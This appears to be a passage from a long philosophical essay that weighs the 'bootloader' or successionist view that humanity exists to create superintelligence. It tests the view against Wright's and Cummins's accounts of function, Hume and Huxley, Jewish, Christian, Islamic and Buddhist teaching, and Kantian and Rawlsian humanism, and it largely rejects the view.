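Her first reason matches an account of function that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate. On this account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. *"Why" Functions* (1987), a doctoral dissertation, splits this into two conditions. The effect must result from the thing's presence, and having that effect must help to bring about the thing's presence. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers. Manufacturers put them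 on cars because they clear water, so clearing water is their function. Wipers also squeak, but squeaking isn't their function because it isn't why they are fitted.

In living things, natural selection takes the place of the manufacturer. In the version Buller sets out, a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in its evolutionary history, selection favored the trait over alternatives because it had produced that effect.

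The beak passes this test. Suppose some finches in a population have stout beaks and others have slender ones, and a drought leaves mostly hard seeds. The stout-beaked birds eat better and raise more chicks, which inherit their beaks. After enough generations, nearly every finch has a stout beak, and it has one because its ancestors' beaks cracked seeds.

Better brains presumably helped our ancestors find food, make tools, learn from one another and deal with rivals, and those effects explain why we have such brains. Building computers isn't part of the explanation, because nobody had built one when these brains evolved. On Wright's account, then, building computers is a by-product of the human brain, as the thud is a by-product of the heart.

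Davis tries to fill this gap with an "evolution fairy". The fairy wants a superintelligence, because nothing would be fitter than a mind that can improve and copy itself without limit. But computer chips can't assemble themselves in nature, so she starts with carbon and waits for it to produce someone who can make chips. This explains well why biological minds may have had to come first. But natural selection can't favour a trait for what it will lead to millions of years later. The fairy has that foresight, so if she existed, humans would have a function in the way that wipers do.

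Humans could acquire this function without a fairy if superintelligences seeded planets with people because people build superintelligences. The people on those planets would then be there because of what they lead to. But Davis says that if digital minds had come first, they would almost certainly never have made us, and asks, "What would we be 'for'?" So on her view, humans don't meet Wright's requirement that superintelligence help bring them about.

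Her other reason, that a thing's purpose is what it "in fact contributes", fits a rival account better. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defines a part's function as what it contributes to something the larger system can do. The heart's pumping helps to explain how blood circulates, however hearts originated. Cummins rejects the idea that a function explains why something is there. He imagines a stone that falls from a ruined building and lodges in a mosaic, where local people use its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time is the stone's function, but it isn't why the stone is there.

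If we treat the Earth as a system that can produce superintelligence, then on Cummins's account humans have the function of building it, provided they succeed. But they get many other functions just as easily. In the system by which malaria spreads, people have the function of feeding mosquitoes. AI can also have a function that serves humans, such as helping people get well in a hospital that uses it to read scans. Cummins's account lets us choose which ability of which system to explain, and it doesn't rank the resulting functions.

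It also means Davis has to give up the claim she most wants to make, that building superintelligence explains why humans exist. She imagines aliens who visit in 10,000 years and find only the machines. They could reasonably infer that somebody had built the machines. However, Cummins points out that we can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is there.

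Wright's defenders would reply to Cummins that animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped blood. It makes little difference for humanity who is right, because building superintelligence isn't our function on Wright's account and is one of very many on Cummins's.

Having a function is also little evidence of value. The hooks on a tapeworm's head pass Wright's test, because they are there to hold the worm to its host's gut, but a doctor who removes the worm does nothing wrong by stopping them from doing so.

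### From what happens to what is good

Suppose the universe does tend towards greater intelligence. To conclude that greater intelligence is good, we need another premise, that whatever the universe tends towards is good. The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed this kind of gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He complained that moral writers described what *is* the case and then suddenly started saying what *ought* to be, without explaining how they got from one to the other.

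The missing premise is hard to believe once it is stated. Every human body tends towards death. One reader replied to the *Notes* by imagining a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients should return to the soil. Verdon could answer that a dead body isn't a smarter civilization. That is true, but he would then be choosing among the universe's tendencies, and he would need a reason beyond the fact that the universe tends that way. His own principles even give some support to letting the tumour grow, since the *Notes* say that the universe favours arrangements of matter that are better at replicating.

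The biologist T. H. Huxley made the classic case against taking moral guidance from evolution in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He accepted the science and was Darwin's most famous defender, but he pointed out that thieves and murderers follow nature just as much as philanthropists do. He also thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" misled people, because "fittest" sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens. Similarly, a mind that can copy itself endlessly is very fit, whether or not it is good.

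Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on fighting the cosmic process, not copying it. In an introduction he added the following year, he compared society to a garden. Nature produced both the gardener and the weeds, but the garden lasts only as long as the gardener keeps weeding. Huxley may have overstated the conflict, since evolution also produced parental love, which nobody has to fight. Still, we decide which of evolution's products to keep by asking what they are like.

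Some philosophers think Hume's gap is narrower than it looks. Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that what is good for a living thing depends on the kind of thing it is, so deep roots are good in an oak. But even if she is right, this doesn't support the successionist's view, because the good for humans would depend on how humans live and flourish, not on what might replace them.

The claim that greater intelligence is inevitable doesn't give people a reason to help bring it about either. If it is coming whatever anyone does, urging people to help is pointless. But if people can stop it, as the worries about regulation in the *Notes* imply, they still need a reason not to. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit says we should be sceptical as soon as anyone claims to understand "the arc of history", because every genocidal ideology has made that claim. This doesn't show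 that the claim is false about AI, but it is a good reason to ask for more than a claim about where history is heading.

A successionist's best reply is to drop the claim that the growth of intelligence has a purpose and argue only that its results are valuable. She can say that consciousness, understanding and joy are worth having for their own sake, and that she supports the growth of intelligence because it happens to produce more of them. Hume would not object, because she has stated her values openly. Gould's argument would not count against her either, since a trend that arose by chance can still have good results.

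The reply is sound, but it means she can support the growth of intelligence only where it produces those things. If a slower course, or one in which people and machines both continue, would produce more understanding and joy, she should prefer it by her own values.

Davis partly accepts this. She says that a superintelligence must be good in itself to be worth creating, and she calls this claim the most tenuous part of her case. She defends it mainly by arguing that if goodness is real, silicon minds should be able to find it too. That may be true, but many people know what is right and still don't do it.

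## What place do religions give to human beings?

A creator, unlike evolution, could give someone a task. If God made the world, it has a purpose in the ordinary sense, because God wanted something in making it. Believers have long disagreed about whether humans are what God wanted or only a means to it, and the same scripture can contain both views.

### Humans as the crown of creation

In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes humans last, "in our image", and gives them "dominion" over the fish, the birds and everything that moves on the earth. This makes them unique and supreme among earthly creatures, but not quite the point of everything, because God finds the light, the seas, the plants and the animals good before any human exists to use them.

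Psalm 8 asks why God, who made the moon and stars, should care about people at all: "What is man, that thou art mindful of him?" It answers that God made man "a little lower than the angels" and gave him dominion over the animals. In the psalm, humans owe this high rank to God's attention.

One of the strongest Jewish statements of human importance comes from the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE. In Sefaria's translation, *Mishna, Sanhedrin 4:5*, everyone is obliged to say, "For my sake the world was created." The line is part of a warning to witnesses in capital trials. The rabbis explain that God created one human first to teach that destroying a single life is like destroying a world. (Some versions of the text limit this to a life "of Israel".) They add that a mint's coins are all alike, but God stamps everyone with Adam's seal and no two people are the same. Since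 everyone has to say the sentence, it can't mean that the world belongs to the speaker, and a witness who says it has to recognize that the accused can say it too.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argued for this kind of conviction in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, abridged in English as *Of God and His Creatures*. He says that God cares for rational creatures for their own sake and for other creatures for the sake of rational ones. One of his reasons is that rational creatures control their own acts. A tool acts only when someone uses it, so people look after it for the sake of the work, but a free agent isn't a tool in this way. Another reason is that God is the final end of the universe, and only beings with intellect can reach that end, by knowing and loving him. Aquinas compares rational creatures to the soldiers in an army, who win the victory the army exists for, while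 the grooms and armourers are there for the soldiers.

Aquinas's comparison with an army doesn't offer the reassurance he needs, because generals sacrifice soldiers for victories that the dead never enjoy. His argument works only if each person shares in the end they serve, which he thinks each can do by knowing and loving God.

The Catholic Church repeated the idea at the Second Vatican Council. The *Pastoral Constitution on the Church in the Modern World* (Holy See, 1965), usually called *Gaudium et spes*, describes humans as the "center and crown" of all things on earth. Section 24 calls man "the only creature on earth which God willed for itself", where "on earth" leaves room for angels. The same sentence adds that man finds himself only by giving himself to others, so the council didn't think that being an end excuses anyone from being useful to others.

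In the Qur'an (2:30), God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on the earth. The angels protest that humans will spread corruption and shed blood, and God replies that he knows what they do not. Many translators render *khalifa* as "deputy", which gives humans great importance without making them the ultimate purpose, since a deputy acts on someone else's behalf. But the word can also mean "successor". Some early commentators read it that way, saying that humans had replaced an earlier kind of being, the jinn, who were made of fire and had ruined the earth.

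### Humans as one creature among many

The Book of Job takes a much less flattering view of human beings. Job, a good man who has lost his children, his wealth and his health, demands an explanation from God. God answers out of a whirlwind with questions, beginning with "Where wast thou when I laid the foundations of the earth?" He describes rain that falls on deserts where nobody lives, a wild ox that will never pull a plough, and Leviathan, a sea monster that no human can tame. None of this is any use to people, and God plainly delights in it. But he doesn't treat Job as a tool, and he speaks to Job directly, which Job's friends didn't expect him to do.

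The rabbis of the Talmud asked why God made Adam last. OU Torah's *Sanhedrin* lists four of their answers. One is that God prepared the world for humans, as a king builds and decorates a palace before he brings in the guests. Another is that if people grow proud, someone can remind them that even the gnat came first. If the world was prepared for whoever came last, it could have been prepared for a machine that came after humans. But the second answer implies that the order of arrival doesn't determine rank. Rabbi Adin Steinsaltz explains that humans are superior only when they do their creator's will, and that a person who fails to do it is lower than the gnat.

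According to a text on Sefaria, the Hasidic rabbi Simcha Bunem carried a slip of paper in each pocket. One had the Mishnah's sentence that the world was created for his sake, and the other had Abraham's words, "I am but dust and ashes." He took out whichever he needed.

Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, thought the Mishnah's sentence was false if taken literally. He argued against it in a chapter of his *Guide of the Perplexed* that one English edition titles *The Universe has No other Purpose*. *Maimonides' Critique of Anthropocentrism and Teleology* (2021) ranks that chapter among the most provocative in the *Guide*.

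Maimonides first asks whether God could have made humans without making the heavens. If God could, and everything exists for the sake of humans, then the heavens are pointless, because humans don't need them. Our bodies contain carbon made in stars, but that doesn't defeat the argument, because an all-powerful God could have made carbon without stars.

Next, Maimonides supposes that the universe exists for humans and that humans exist to serve God. He asks what the service is for, since it doesn't make God more perfect. If the answer is that it makes people more perfect, we can ask what their perfection is for, and keep asking until someone says that God simply willed it. Maimonides thinks we might as well say so at the start. God willed that there should be humans, stars and angels, and each "exists for its own sake, and not because of some other thing".

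Maimonides allows some exceptions, such as plants, which he thinks exist to feed animals. This raises the question of why humans couldn't exist for something higher, especially as he believed that the heavenly spheres were alive and that bodiless minds called Intelligences ranked above them, with humans "exceedingly inferior" to both. He says that thinking the spheres exist for us is like thinking that a country chose its king to keep burglars out of your house. But he never suggests that humans exist for the spheres, and he thought that a human being was "itself the purpose of its own existence".

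The Qur'an also has passages that humble people. One (40:57) says that the creation of the heavens and the earth is greater than that of humankind. Another (35:15–16) says that people need God but God doesn't need them, and that if he wished, he could do away with them and bring "a new creation". A Muslim therefore has scriptural grounds for thinking that humanity holds its position only as long as God wills, though the verse gives the right to end it only to God.

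Most Buddhist traditions teach that no creator gave the world a purpose. In the *Brahmajala Sutta*, an early discourse, a new world forms and a single being is reborn in it, grows lonely, and wishes for company. Other beings then appear because of their own past deeds, but he concludes that he created them, and they believe him. The story explains belief in a creator as a mistake about cause and effect.

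Human birth is still precious in this teaching. The Buddha compared its rarity to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once every hundred years, would put its head through a yoke floating on the ocean. Teachers usually explain that humans suffer enough to want a way out and have enough leisure to look for one, while the gods are too comfortable to try. On this account, a human birth has great instrumental value because it makes awakening possible. But the awakening comes to the person who lived that life, or to a later being in the same chain of rebirths, rather than to a stranger who then has no use for her. Whoever awakens can then help others.

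### Are people instruments of God's glory?

Even believers who put humans at the centre of creation usually think humans exist for God. In Isaiah 43:7, God speaks of everyone he created "for my glory". In the Qur'an (51:56), he says he created jinn and humans only to worship him. In *Pirkei Avot*, a collection of rabbinic sayings, Yohanan ben Zakkai tells anyone who has learned a great deal of Torah not to take credit for it, "because for such a purpose were you created".

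This looks like an assigned purpose, and an unattractive one. A king who bred subjects to praise him would be using them, and would also be rather pathetic. The philosopher Kurt Baier later made a similar objection to any purpose that comes from God. If the objection succeeds, religious people have always been means to someone else's end, and a superintelligence would only change whose end they serve.

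The usual answer begins by denying that God gets anything out of it. In the next verse of the Qur'an (51:57), God says that he wants no provision from his creatures and doesn't want them to feed him. Aquinas likewise argues in *Contra Gentiles* that God orders all things to his own goodness, but that nothing they do adds to it and it would be perfect without them. Unlike the king, who wants praise because he lacks something, perhaps confidence, God has no need that he could be exploiting anyone to meet.

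But someone can need nothing from people and still not care about them. A very rich man may need nothing from the people he keeps on his island for amusement, and he would still be treating them as toys.

The answer therefore depends mostly on its second half, that God's purpose consists partly in the good of his creatures. The Westminster Shorter Catechism, a Protestant teaching text from the 1640s, gives the chief end of man as "to glorify God, and to enjoy him for ever", and counts these as one end. Aquinas agrees that people are "further referable to God", but he adds that the good things God gives them are for them and not "for the profit of any other creature". *Gaudium et spes* makes a similar reply to atheists who think that people must be free of God to be ends in themselves. In the Holy See's text, God calls a human being "as a son" to share in his happiness.

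Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century New England minister, argued in a dissertation published after his death that God's final purpose in creating the world was God himself. He defended this purpose against the charge of selfishness by arguing that God's goodness naturally overflows, as the sun gives out light, and gives creatures knowledge, holiness and happiness. Edwards thought creatures' happiness consists in delighting in God, so he concluded that acting for himself and acting for their sake are the same thing for God.

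Edwards also saw that something can be an end in itself without being the original reason for acting. A man may marry because he likes company. Once he has a family, he values peace and fairness in it for their own sake, but they weren't his reason for marrying, since he couldn't have wanted peace in a family he didn't yet have. In the same way, God's love for particular people can be real even if it wasn't his original reason for making a world.

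The answer works well for people who end up happy, but it is much harder to apply to the damned. Edwards believed that hell also glorifies God, because eternal punishment displays his justice. If so, the damned serve God's glory and get no good from it, and God comes very close to treating them merely as means. Some theologians reply that the damned chose their fate freely and that God offered them happiness first, and others hold that everyone will be saved in the end. Believers who accept the first reply must still explain why God would make someone he knew would choose hell. The second reply avoids the problem, but most churches have rejected it.

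### Could a superintelligence take God's place?

A successionist might use this answer to argue that if people can live for something greater without being degraded, that something could be a superintelligence.

The first half of the answer, that God needs nothing from humans, does not carry over to a superintelligence that humans built, because it would have needed them in order to exist. Once it was running, it might need nothing more from them, but they would then be as useless to it as a bootloader is after the operating system has started.

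The second half is even harder to transfer. Suppose a farm worker died in 1300. On the Christian account, she can know and enjoy God as fully as any pope, because God was there in 1300 and she will meet him after death. But she can't enjoy anything a superintelligence discovers seven centuries later. She may have contributed slightly to its creation by raising children whose descendants became engineers, but its purposes don't include her good. A superintelligence could care for the people who lived alongside it, and even arrange the world for their benefit, but then those people would be ends as well as means, and the evaluative claim in the bootloader view would be false.

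Aquinas would also object that a superintelligence would be another creature, since he says that God gives people nothing for another creature's profit. He then quotes Deuteronomy's warning not to worship the sun, moon and stars. The psalmists mocked idols as "the work of men's hands", and a superintelligence would fit that description. This is a reason not to worship it, but people make their children too, so being made by people doesn't show that it would have no worth.

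One part of Edwards's reasoning is easier for a successionist to use. He imagined a perfectly fair judge who regards each being in proportion to its greatness and goodness. Compared with God, all of creation would be like dust on the scales. If God were replaced with a mind a billion times greater than ours, the same judge would presumably give most of his regard to that mind. Faggella's claim that a more capable being has more moral value works in roughly this way. For Edwards, people are not disposable because he thinks the greatest being gives them its own happiness. Nobody can assume that a machine would do the same, so what the argument implies for people depends heavily on the greater being's character.

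Believers can hold these views and still accept that greater minds are possible. Psalm 8 and Aquinas both place angels above humans, and God could intend people to build minds greater than their own, just as he could intend a couple to have a brilliant child. Teilhard expected evolution to go far beyond present human beings, though he thought they would personally be part of its final state.

### Leo XIV on surpassing humanity

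Pope Leo XIV addressed this subject in his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter titled *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That day was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which an earlier Pope Leo defended workers in the industrial age.

In sections 112 to 130, Leo argues against the idea that humanity is something to surpass. One of his reasons is that when people think this way, some lives begin to seem less worthy than others.

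If a superintelligence is better than us because it reasons faster and remembers more, then we can rank people by the same standard. A woman with advanced dementia reasons slowly and remembers little. Someone who says that humanity should make way for better minds because they think better will find it awkward to explain why the woman shouldn't make way for her grandson.

A successionist could again appeal to a threshold, this time one below which differences in ability don't count, but he would still have to justify it. Leo's own tradition offers a better reply, since Catholics believe that angels surpass humans, and this hasn't led them to think less of people with dementia. Ranking kinds of being therefore doesn't always lead to ranking people. Leo's argument works best against those who rank beings by ability and treat that ranking as a measure of whose lives matter.

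According to the Vatican's official summary, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo places human greatness "not in technical power, but rather in freedom, love, and grace", and gives special weight to care for the weakest. His letter contrasts two building projects in the Bible, the Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem, and he asks which of them people want to contribute to. He presents technical progress as an instrument, with the dignity of the person as the test of whether it is going well. This is almost the reverse of the bootloader view, which treats people as the instrument.

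The summary also gives AI's lack of experiences, values and feelings as a factual reason why it should not have supremacy over human intelligence. This is a weaker foundation than the claim about dignity, because nobody knows whether future systems will have experiences, and if some did, the reason would no longer hold. The woman with dementia would still have her dignity, because it never depended on her being better than a machine at anything.

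Christians can't object to every way of surpassing the human, since they hope for one themselves. *Gaudium et spes* says that Christ raised human nature "to a divine dignity", and that longer biological life can't satisfy the desire for a higher one. Dante invented the word *trasumanar*, meaning "to pass beyond the human", for this change. Transhumanists offer something similar, but only to people who live long enough and can afford it. Christians believe God offers the change to everyone, including people who are poor, disabled or already dead, and that the person survives it.

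### A Buddhist response

A Buddhist has less reason than Leo to defend human nature as such. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), by Thomas Doctor, Olaf Witkowski and other scientists and scholars of Buddhism, argues that we can't decide what we owe a new kind of being by asking what it is made of, or whether it evolved or was designed. The paper looks instead at how much the being cares about, which ranges from a bacterium's search for sugar to a person's worry about the next generation. Its highest example is the bodhisattva, who vows to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient life, and it suggests that this vow could guide how intelligence grows in both machines and people.

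Page and Faggella might welcome the first half of this, because it gives no privilege to biology. But the second half is an argument against any successionist who would discard humans. If a greater mind is one that cares about more beings, then a mind that stopped caring about humans would become a lesser one. The argument's weakness is that it depends partly on how intelligence is defined. A machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals while caring about nobody, and refusing to call it intelligent wouldn't protect anyone from it.

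The Dalai Lama has taken machine minds more seriously than most religious leaders have. In conversations with scientists published as *Gentle Bridges* (1992), he did not rule out that a stream of consciousness might one day enter a computer, if the computer could support it. In that case, some future machines might be us, in the same sense that Buddhists think any later rebirth is us. This is closer to what transhumanists hope for than to what Sutton describes, although nobody would need to upload anything.

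### Which beliefs would fail?

If humans were worth nothing except as a means to greater intelligence, Aquinas would be wrong that God cares for them for their own sake, and so would the council that said God willed them for themselves. The Mishnah's warning to witnesses would also be wrong, since a witness whose lie killed a man who could no longer help build AI would have destroyed nothing that mattered. Paul's claim that Christ "loved me and gave Himself up for me" would be very strange if Paul's usefulness were the only thing about him worth loving.

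The evaluative claim, that humans matter only as a means to greater intelligence, would also conflict with traditions that never put humans at the centre. Maimonides denied that the universe exists for people, but he held that every star, angel and human has its own purpose, which humans would lack if the claim were true. A bodhisattva vows to free all beings from suffering because the suffering is bad for them, which presupposes that they matter apart from what they produce. In the Book of Job, God tells Job that much of the world has nothing to do with him, but doesn't conclude that Job's pain is unimportant.

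Other beliefs would be unaffected. Humans could still be dust and ashes, lower than the angels and created after the gnat. God could still have made the wilderness for reasons of his own, human birth could still be rare, and people could still hold the earth on loan. They might still have a duty to worship. But believers could no longer reply that God wants people's worship partly for their own good, so Baier's objection would be much harder to answer.

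Believers could also lose something if the evaluative claim is false but machines become more powerful than people. Genesis gives humans dominion over the animals and doesn't mention machines, but humans could hardly be said to have dominion over the earth if they no longer decided what happened on it. A Muslim might wonder what purpose humans serve as God's deputies if another being manages the earth. These are losses of supremacy, an idea believers are somewhat used to because they have long thought that there were angels above them.

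## Why does humanism treat people as ends in themselves?

Someone who doesn't believe in God, or doesn't want human worth to depend on him, has to find that worth in people themselves. Humanists have based it on different things about people, and a superior mind would threaten some of these much more than others.

### Pico's self-made creature

In 1486, at age 23, the Italian nobleman Giovanni Pico della Mirandola wrote the speech now known as the *Oration on the Dignity of Man*. He planned to give it in Rome before a public debate on 900 theses, but the pope stopped the debate. Later editors added the words about dignity to the title.

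Pico was a Christian, and he began with his own version of the creation story. God has finished the world and wants someone to admire it, but he has already used up all his models and filled every place. So he makes a creature with no fixed nature, and tells Adam that he may shape himself, sinking to the level of the beasts or rising to that of the angels. For Pico, human dignity lies in this freedom to choose what to become, which other creatures lack.

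Nobody can do another person's self-making for him. A man who stops drinking at fifty and rebuilds his life has achieved something, and a machine's ability to rewrite its own code overnight doesn't diminish that achievement. If humans existed instead to admire the world, a superior mind would threaten their purpose, because a machine that understood every galaxy would do it better.

The machine would still end human uniqueness, since its nature would be even less fixed than ours. Pico's account also protects people less than it seems to. He says a man who lives only for his appetites is really a plant, so people can apparently lose their dignity by choosing badly. He also wanted humans to become as much like angels as they could, which makes him hard to cite in defense of keeping humanity as it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes the *Oration* in his history of transhumanist thought.

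### Kant on price and dignity

Kant based human dignity on a capacity that people have even when they misuse it. His *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) starts with ends, the things people act for. Most ends have worth only because someone wants them. A violin, for example, has worth only if someone wants to play it or hear it. If all worth were like this, morality could never bind a person who wanted the wrong things. Kant thinks morality binds everyone, so he concludes that something must have worth that doesn't depend on anyone's wants. He says this is "the human being and in general every rational being".

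Kant argues that a person can't help treating her own existence as an end. Her reason for doing so is that she is a rational being, and every other rational being has the same reason. She therefore has to recognize them as ends too. Kant concludes in his formula of humanity that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means".

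A critic could object that every football fan supports her own team for the same reason, that it's hers, and this doesn't oblige her to support anyone else's. Kant's argument requires that the woman regards herself as an end because she is rational rather than because she is herself. In a footnote, he admits that he is only assuming this for now and promises to support it in the last part of the book. Philosophers still disagree about whether he does.

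Kant also uses "end" in an unusual way, to mean something that limits what anyone may do while pursuing other goals. An end is normally something to bring about, such as a finished bridge, but people already exist. If the goal were to produce as much rational nature as possible, a superintelligence might be the best way to do it, and people might be raw material. Kant rules this out by saying that no other end can replace a person and make her merely a means to it.

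Kant contrasts price with dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and it has dignity if nothing can. Skill and diligence in work have a "market price", because they meet people's needs. Wit, imagination and humour have a "fancy price", because people enjoy them. Keeping promises and being kind on principle have an inner worth, which he says doesn't lie in their effects.

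Kant's distinction between price and dignity helps sort out what a superintelligence could take from people. If a machine translates contracts faster than a human translator, it lowers the market price of his skill. If it tells better jokes, it may lower the fancy price of his wit, though his friends will probably still prefer his. But if he keeps a promise to visit his father in hospital, that is worth no less because a machine keeps a million promises an hour. People who base their self-respect on being clever could still lose a great deal, and Kant would offer them little comfort, because he held that cleverness always had a price.

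### The final purpose of creation

Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) asks what humans are for. If things in nature exist for the sake of other things, then plants exist to feed grazing animals, grazing animals exist to feed predators, and all of them exist for humans to use. Humans then seem to be nature's ultimate purpose on earth, because only they can form purposes and arrange everything else into a system that serves them.

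But Kant sees that the series can also be read backwards, as the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus had suggested. Grazing animals exist to stop plants from choking one another, beasts of prey exist to keep the grazers down, and humans exist to hunt the animals and keep the balance. On this reading, the human being has "only the rank of a means", in the Cambridge translation of *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, an appendix to the same book. The modern bootloader view is similar, with computers in place of the balance of nature. Kant also sees no evidence that nature favours humans, since plague, hunger and floods spare them no more than other animals.

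Kant therefore looks for a *final* purpose, one that doesn't depend on any further purpose. He finds it in human beings as moral beings, who can act on a law they give themselves whatever nature makes them want. We can no longer ask what such beings exist for. Nothing in nature is a final purpose. Human happiness isn't, partly because people keep changing their minds about what it is and are never content for long when they get it. The skill and self-discipline that Kant calls culture aren't either, because they only prepare people for something else. In section 86, Kant adds that without humans the whole of creation would be a mere desert, existing in vain.

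A superintelligence might well replace humans as nature's ultimate purpose. Humans held that status because nothing else on earth could set purposes, and a machine could perhaps set better ones and organize the world around them. But it couldn't replace humans as the final purpose, because more than one being can have that status at once. If it makes no sense to ask what a moral being is for, then producing a greater mind can't be its purpose, however great that mind is.

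Kant's reasons are hard to accept in full. He locates moral freedom in people as they are in themselves, beyond anything science can observe, and many philosophers think there is no such thing. Someone who rejects that part can still keep the more modest claim that people can consider any purpose a theory gives them and decide it's a bad one. A beak can't do this with its purpose of cracking nuts. The difference is important, but it doesn't prove that people have absolute worth.

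### What if the machine were rational too?

Kant says that we can't ask what man exists for, and immediately adds "and so of every rational creature". In his formula of humanity, "humanity" likewise means rational nature, not the species. As early as 1755, in a book on the heavens, he guessed that the inhabitants of Saturn would think much better than people do. When he wrote about dignity thirty years later, he never suggested that a better thinker could treat people as tools.

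A machine with the right kind of reason would therefore also be an end in itself. Humans would no longer be unique, but they would keep their dignity, just as a first child doesn't matter less when a second is born.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that someone counts as a full member of society if she has two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, a view of what makes a life worthwhile. The paper argues that neither power requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person with the same moral standing as ours. It also argues that human dignity rests on our higher faculties rather than on "the qualities we share with shrimp".

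They don't believe that any current AI system has the two powers, or that future systems will acquire them by accident. Engineers would probably have to build them deliberately. The powers would also have to last, because a person uses them over a whole life, so a program that runs for a few minutes is a poor candidate. The machine would only have to match an ordinary person in the relevant respects, and wouldn't need to be a superintelligence.

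Rawls's account allows that a machine with no feelings could be a person. Many people will find this absurd, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect some readers to reject the account for that reason. It would be hard to explain what such a machine could lose. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer that it would have aims, and that others could wrong it by blocking them. Both views support human dignity, because people have both the moral powers and feelings.

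It is less clear what a superior mind would owe people. Kant imagines all rational beings as members of a "kingdom of ends", in which each makes the moral law and obeys it. He allows for a sovereign who isn't subject to anyone else's will, but only if that sovereign is completely independent, with no needs and unlimited power. A superintelligence would need electricity and spare parts, so it would be an ordinary member, and Kant says that duty applies to every member equally. If it was rational in his sense, it would therefore have a duty to treat people as ends, though it might not fulfill that duty.

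A greater intelligence might be brilliant at reaching its goals but unable to ask whether it should have them. Kant would then class it as a thing, with great value as a tool but no dignity, and sacrificing people for it would be no more justified than sacrificing them for a telescope.

### Should worth rise with ability?

If a capacity gives people their worth, it seems that more of that capacity should give more worth. Faggella's idea of a worthy successor depends on reasoning like this. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers how a being might matter more than we do. It might have far more happiness, reason or creativity than people, or some other valuable capacity that we can't imagine. Or it might split and merge in ways that make it impossible to count as one person.

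Schwitzgebel replies to the first possibility that we don't treat one another this way. People who feel unusually strong joy and misery don't deserve more consideration than calm people, and good reasoners don't deserve more than bad ones. This suggests that there is a threshold above which everyone has the same full moral standing. Rawls illustrated the idea with a circle, in which some points are closer to the centre than others but all are equally inside. On this view, a superintelligence would have the same moral standing as us, even if it surpassed us in everything else.

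Like a successionist who puts the threshold just above humans, a humanist has to explain why she puts hers where she does. She could say that it's where someone becomes able to ask for reasons and answer for their actions. If a farmer diverts a stream, his neighbour can demand an explanation and judge whether it's a good one. A neighbour who could judge it a thousand times faster would have no greater right to an explanation. Children acquire this ability gradually, so the threshold is blurred, but that doesn't imply that there is another threshold above us.

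Schwitzgebel's second possibility is that there is another line above humans. Sea turtles can probably feel pain but can't think about ethical rules, while humans can do both. Perhaps some future mind will have a further capacity as far beyond us as ethics is beyond turtles. He admits he can only describe this capacity abstractly, but nobody can rule it out.

Even so, a higher status for them might not reduce ours. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) distinguishes two ways moral status could come in degrees. In the first, beings with higher status have extra kinds of protection, just as adults have a right to vote that children lack. That right doesn't weaken a child's right not to be beaten. In the second, everyone has the same protections, but those of higher beings weigh more, so people would lose whenever their protections conflicted with those of higher beings. Successionists who want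 humans to make way need something like the second version. The paper also notes that Wendler (2023) challenges the idea of higher status by denying that any property can enhance a being's moral status.

The threshold reply helps much less if the superior mind has more at stake than a person does. Suppose it can feel a thousand times as much joy. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, could grant it the same status as a person and still give it nearly all the resources. A Kantian can defend people better, because she doesn't think that more joy for one being makes it permissible to use another merely as a means.

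Treating persons equally is also difficult when it is unclear how to count them. Schwitzgebel imagines a mind that splits into a hundred copies and later merges again. He doesn't think there is always a fact about whether it should count as one person or a hundred. If it splits the day before an election, "one person, one vote" becomes a very bad rule for everyone else. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think artificial persons would have claims of their own but would differ too much from us to have identical rights. So humans could keep their full dignity in such a world and still lose most of their say in how it is run.

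### Williams and the human prejudice

Kant's account has trouble with humans who can't reason, such as newborns and people with very advanced dementia. His defenders have suggested ways to include them, but the philosopher Bernard Williams thought moral consideration doesn't have to depend on a capacity at all. His essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006) argues that "it's a human being" can be a good enough reason by itself.

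Williams begins with the idea that humans have some definite amount of importance to the universe. Many Renaissance humanists thought it was large. Martin Luther thought people were wretched, but he was sure their wretchedness mattered to God. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, impressed by the size of the universe, seems to have thought humans had very little importance. Williams thinks people who feel this way confuse failing a cosmic test with there being no such test. If there is no cosmic point of view, nobody out there finds us insignificant, and people can still be important to each other.

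A humanist can reply to anyone who says that humans are worth nothing in themselves by asking to whom they are worth nothing. The claim that it would simply be better if the universe contained more intelligence relies on a cosmic judge. Williams mocks the idea that the qualities we happen to possess are "being cheered on by the universe".

The reply overlooks that something can be bad without a cosmic judge. An octopus's pain is bad for the octopus, and that may give anyone who could stop it a reason to do so. Similarly, a successionist can say that the joy of future machines will matter to those machines. Williams's argument therefore works better against people who value intelligence for its own sake than against those who care about the minds that will have it.

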